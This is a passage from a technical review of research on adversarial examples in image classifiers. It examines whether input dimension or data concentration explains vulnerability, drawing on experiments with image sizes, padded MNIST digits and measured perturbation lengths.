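When Godfrey and colleagues replaced d in this theorem's factor with the subspace dimension k, their subspace results seemed to conflict with the theorem. They did not call the theory refuted, because its inequalities are loose and because Shafahi and colleagues set out to show that adversarial examples are common, not to predict a success curve.

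The substitution is also doubtful because the theorem applies only if the other classes fill at least half of the space the attacker can search. When only k inputs can change, that space is a thin slice of the cube around one image, and the correct class may fill nearly all of it.

### Real image classes are too concentrated for the theorems

The factor U is the weak point of the data-based explanation. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a cube with sides half the pixel range. Its density is then $2^d$ times that of an even spread over the full cube. For d = 3,072, the theorem guarantees nothing until the $\ell_2$ budget reaches about 26, but a random image has a length of only 32. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes a similar objection, that the argument fails if natural images lie in the middle of their class's region, far from any boundary.

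Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how concentrated real classes are, using their pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes. For each class, they computed the volume of a box that just contains all its images, with sides along the class's principal components (the perpendicular directions of greatest variation). They expressed the volume as $e^{-\lambda d}$. The averages over classes were:

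| Pixels per side | Seeds | Food | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.28 |
| 64 | 1.82 | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| 96 | 2.91 | 2.27 | 2.70 |

At 32 pixels, a typical food class fills about $10^{-1{,}094}$ of the cube, and at 96 pixels about $10^{-27{,}000}$. For a class this concentrated, the theorem gives a useful bound only if the mean squared change per input exceeds λ/π. For food at 32 pixels, that means changing values by about half their range on average, which would destroy the picture. The attacks that fooled the team's networks needed mean squared changes between $5\times10^{-8}$ and $7\times10^{-4}$.

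The exact volumes are doubtful. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, so the team made flipped, cropped and filtered copies until each class had at least 30,000 images. At 96 pixels, d is 27,648, which leaves barely enough images, so the narrowest directions look narrower than they are. A rough calculation for independent images suggests that this adds about 0.4 to λ, too little to explain most of the rise. The copies are not independent, though, so the true error could be larger. The main conclusion holds anyway, because even λ = 0.01 would make the theorem useless at these perturbation sizes.

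A failed guarantee of vulnerability does not prove that a robust classifier exists. A robust classifier also requires well-separated classes, and nobody knows how to check this for natural images. There is some indirect evidence from MNIST. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contained 1% of the training images, yet the average $\ell_2$ distance from an image to the set was 6.59. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3, so the data would have allowed about five times the robustness that the network achieved.

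Shafahi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about dimension from their own theory. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a b×b block, and proved that the best achievable $\ell_2$ robustness then grows by a factor of b, as does the image's $\ell_2$ norm. Half of the proof is that an attacker needs b times the original $\ell_2$ budget against a classifier that averages each block. The density U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the added dimensions.

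Their adversarially trained networks behaved this way. Each time the image's side doubled, from 28 to 56 and then to 112 pixels, an attack needed twice the $\ell_2$ budget to reach the same success rate. Ordinarily trained networks instead became much easier to fool as the images grew, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to weak training.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST enlarged to 56×56, which has 3,136 inputs, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They think CIFAR-10 images are more complex and less concentrated, which would lower the limit on robustness for every classifier. Because the two datasets have nearly the same number of inputs, dimension can explain very little of the difference, which supports the view that the data matter.

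### The same pictures at four sizes

Copying pixels is artificial. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a more realistic test by training 192 networks on pictures shrunk to between 64 and 400 pixels per side. For each dataset and size, they trained four network designs in four ways: normally, on JPEG-compressed images, on denoised images, and with adversarial training.

The attack is only nominally PGD for $\ell_2$. In adversarial training, its budget was 1,000, but opposite corners of the pixel box are only 693 apart even at 400 pixels, so the projection never changes the perturbation. In the final tests, the attack could take up to 5,000 steps.

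The first-order account predicts a 39-fold fall in the required mean squared change from 64 to 400 pixels if the margin and the gradient's $\ell_2$ norm both stay constant. The geometry of the cube gives the same factor at p = 2 if U stays constant, so even a measured 39-fold fall would not have shown which explanation is right.

One of the four designs is a poor test of the prediction. It uses CLIP, a pretrained image encoder that takes 224×224 inputs, so every picture is resized first. The team does not say whether the attack changes the picture before or after resizing, but either way the encoder receives 150,528 values. The encoder's number of inputs therefore cannot explain why the required change fell as the pictures got larger. One possible reason is that enlarging a 64-pixel picture blurs it, while a 400-pixel one keeps its fine detail.

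For the other three designs, the median fall was 14-fold on food and 57-fold on AI-generated pictures, on either side of the predicted 39. The departures are easier to interpret as $\ell_2$ lengths, which should not change at all. Multiplying the published mean squared changes by d and taking the square root gives these lengths for six of the networks:

| Network and pictures | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
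|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, food | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, food | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, food | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| EfficientNet, AI-generated | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| ResNet-50, AI-generated | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| MobileNet with adversarial training, AI-generated | 0.93 | 1.36 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

MobileNet on food comes close to the prediction. But all 12 food networks needed a longer perturbation at 400 pixels than at 64, and so did the four EfficientNets on AI-generated pictures. Under a fixed $\ell_2$ budget, these 16 networks were therefore harder to fool at the larger size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples get easier to make as dimension rises. The required change per pixel does shrink, but for most of the networks the total length of the perturbation does not.

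Differences in margin may explain the food results. Networks for small images were usually less accurate, so their margins were probably smaller. This is a guess, because the team measured neither margins nor gradients.

When the task was to identify which generator made an AI-generated picture, seven of the eight MobileNets and ResNets needed a shorter perturbation at 400 pixels, and the eighth needed the same length. The team suggests that dimension may matter more when a network relies on weak cues. This would make sense if the cues are faint traces that disappear when the picture shrinks, since a network that relies on them at full size would be easy to mislead. But the EfficientNets needed a longer perturbation at 400 pixels on the same task, so the network's design matters as well.

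The team also tested targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label. At 64 pixels, these needed on average 3.5 to 3.8 times the mean squared change of ordinary attacks. At 400 pixels, the ratio was 2.3 for seeds and 2.6 for food, but 3.9 for AI-generated pictures. The team proved that the ratio tends to 1 as d grows, using the same kind of geometry as Shafahi and colleagues. However, the proof assumes that the mean squared change stays constant. If it falls as 1/d, the extra length needed for a targeted attack shrinks only in proportion to the rest of the attack's length, and the theorem does not imply that the gap closes.

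### Inputs beyond the data's own dimension

Haldar and colleagues combine parts of both explanations. In their account, vulnerability depends mainly on how far d exceeds the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which nearby images vary. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, three methods gave estimates of 9, 28 and 32 for the intrinsic dimension. For their photographs of dogs and churches, increasing the resolution from 64 to 320 pixels per side raised d from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 21 to 23.

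The theory splits each first-layer weight vector into a part along the directions in which the data vary, which training shapes to separate the classes, and a part perpendicular to them. Images from the same cluster barely differ in the perpendicular directions, so the second part adds almost the same amount to the neuron's input for all of them, like an extra bias term. This does no harm on ordinary images, and training doesn't remove it. But an attacker can change that amount, which was nearly constant throughout training, by moving an image in the perpendicular directions. The more of these directions there are, the less each input has to change.

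Haldar and colleagues tested whether dimension itself causes the vulnerability by adding grey borders to MNIST digits. The border adds no information and leaves the distance between any two images unchanged. Even so, the networks became less robust as the border widened. The $\ell_2$ budget needed to fool them fell at first and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks also fell, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

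This is the clearest evidence that extra inputs can cause vulnerability by themselves. It also shows that the vulnerability is avoidable, since a network could ignore the border. Haldar and colleagues think adversarial training helps because perturbed images vary in all d directions, leaving none unused. They did not test this, but it would explain why PGD training removed the effect of copied pixels.

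The theorem covers only two-layer networks trained to convergence on well-separated clusters. The intrinsic dimension is also hard to measure. One of the three methods estimates it as 38 for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10, while the other two give CIFAR-10 the higher value.

### Predictions for other norms

An $\ell_\infty$ version of the experiment with four picture sizes would be more informative than the $\ell_2$ one. The first-order account predicts that the smallest successful $\ell_\infty$ budget falls by a factor of 6.25 as pictures grow from 64 to 400 pixels, while the cube theorem gives no reason to expect a fall. The $\ell_\infty$ experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues and by Haldar and colleagues found greater vulnerability at larger sizes, but they used far fewer kinds of network and reported success at chosen budgets instead of the smallest budget for each image.

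The $\ell_2$ results cannot fill this gap because the $\ell_\infty$ budget depends on $\|g\|_1$. This norm equals $\|g\|_2\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1}$, and the participation ratio $\mathrm{PR}_1$ grows in proportion to $d$ only if the gradient stays evenly spread. If larger images lead networks to concentrate on a few regions, $\ell_\infty$ attacks would gain less from the extra inputs. Measuring the participation ratio at each image size would give a first estimate without running new attacks.

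None of these studies compared $\ell_1$ attacks across input sizes. Both explanations predict that the required $\ell_1$ budget rises with input size, by 6.25-fold under the cube theorem and by about 5.2-fold under the first-order account with normally distributed gradient entries. Those figures are too close to tell apart when networks differ as much as these did. The first-order figure would be only about 1.8-fold if the entries had a power-law tail with α = 3, so the comparison would reveal more about the largest gradient entries than about the cause of the vulnerability. It would also need an attack as good as $\ell_1$-APGD at every size, because an attack that gets worse as d grows would make large images look more robust than they are.
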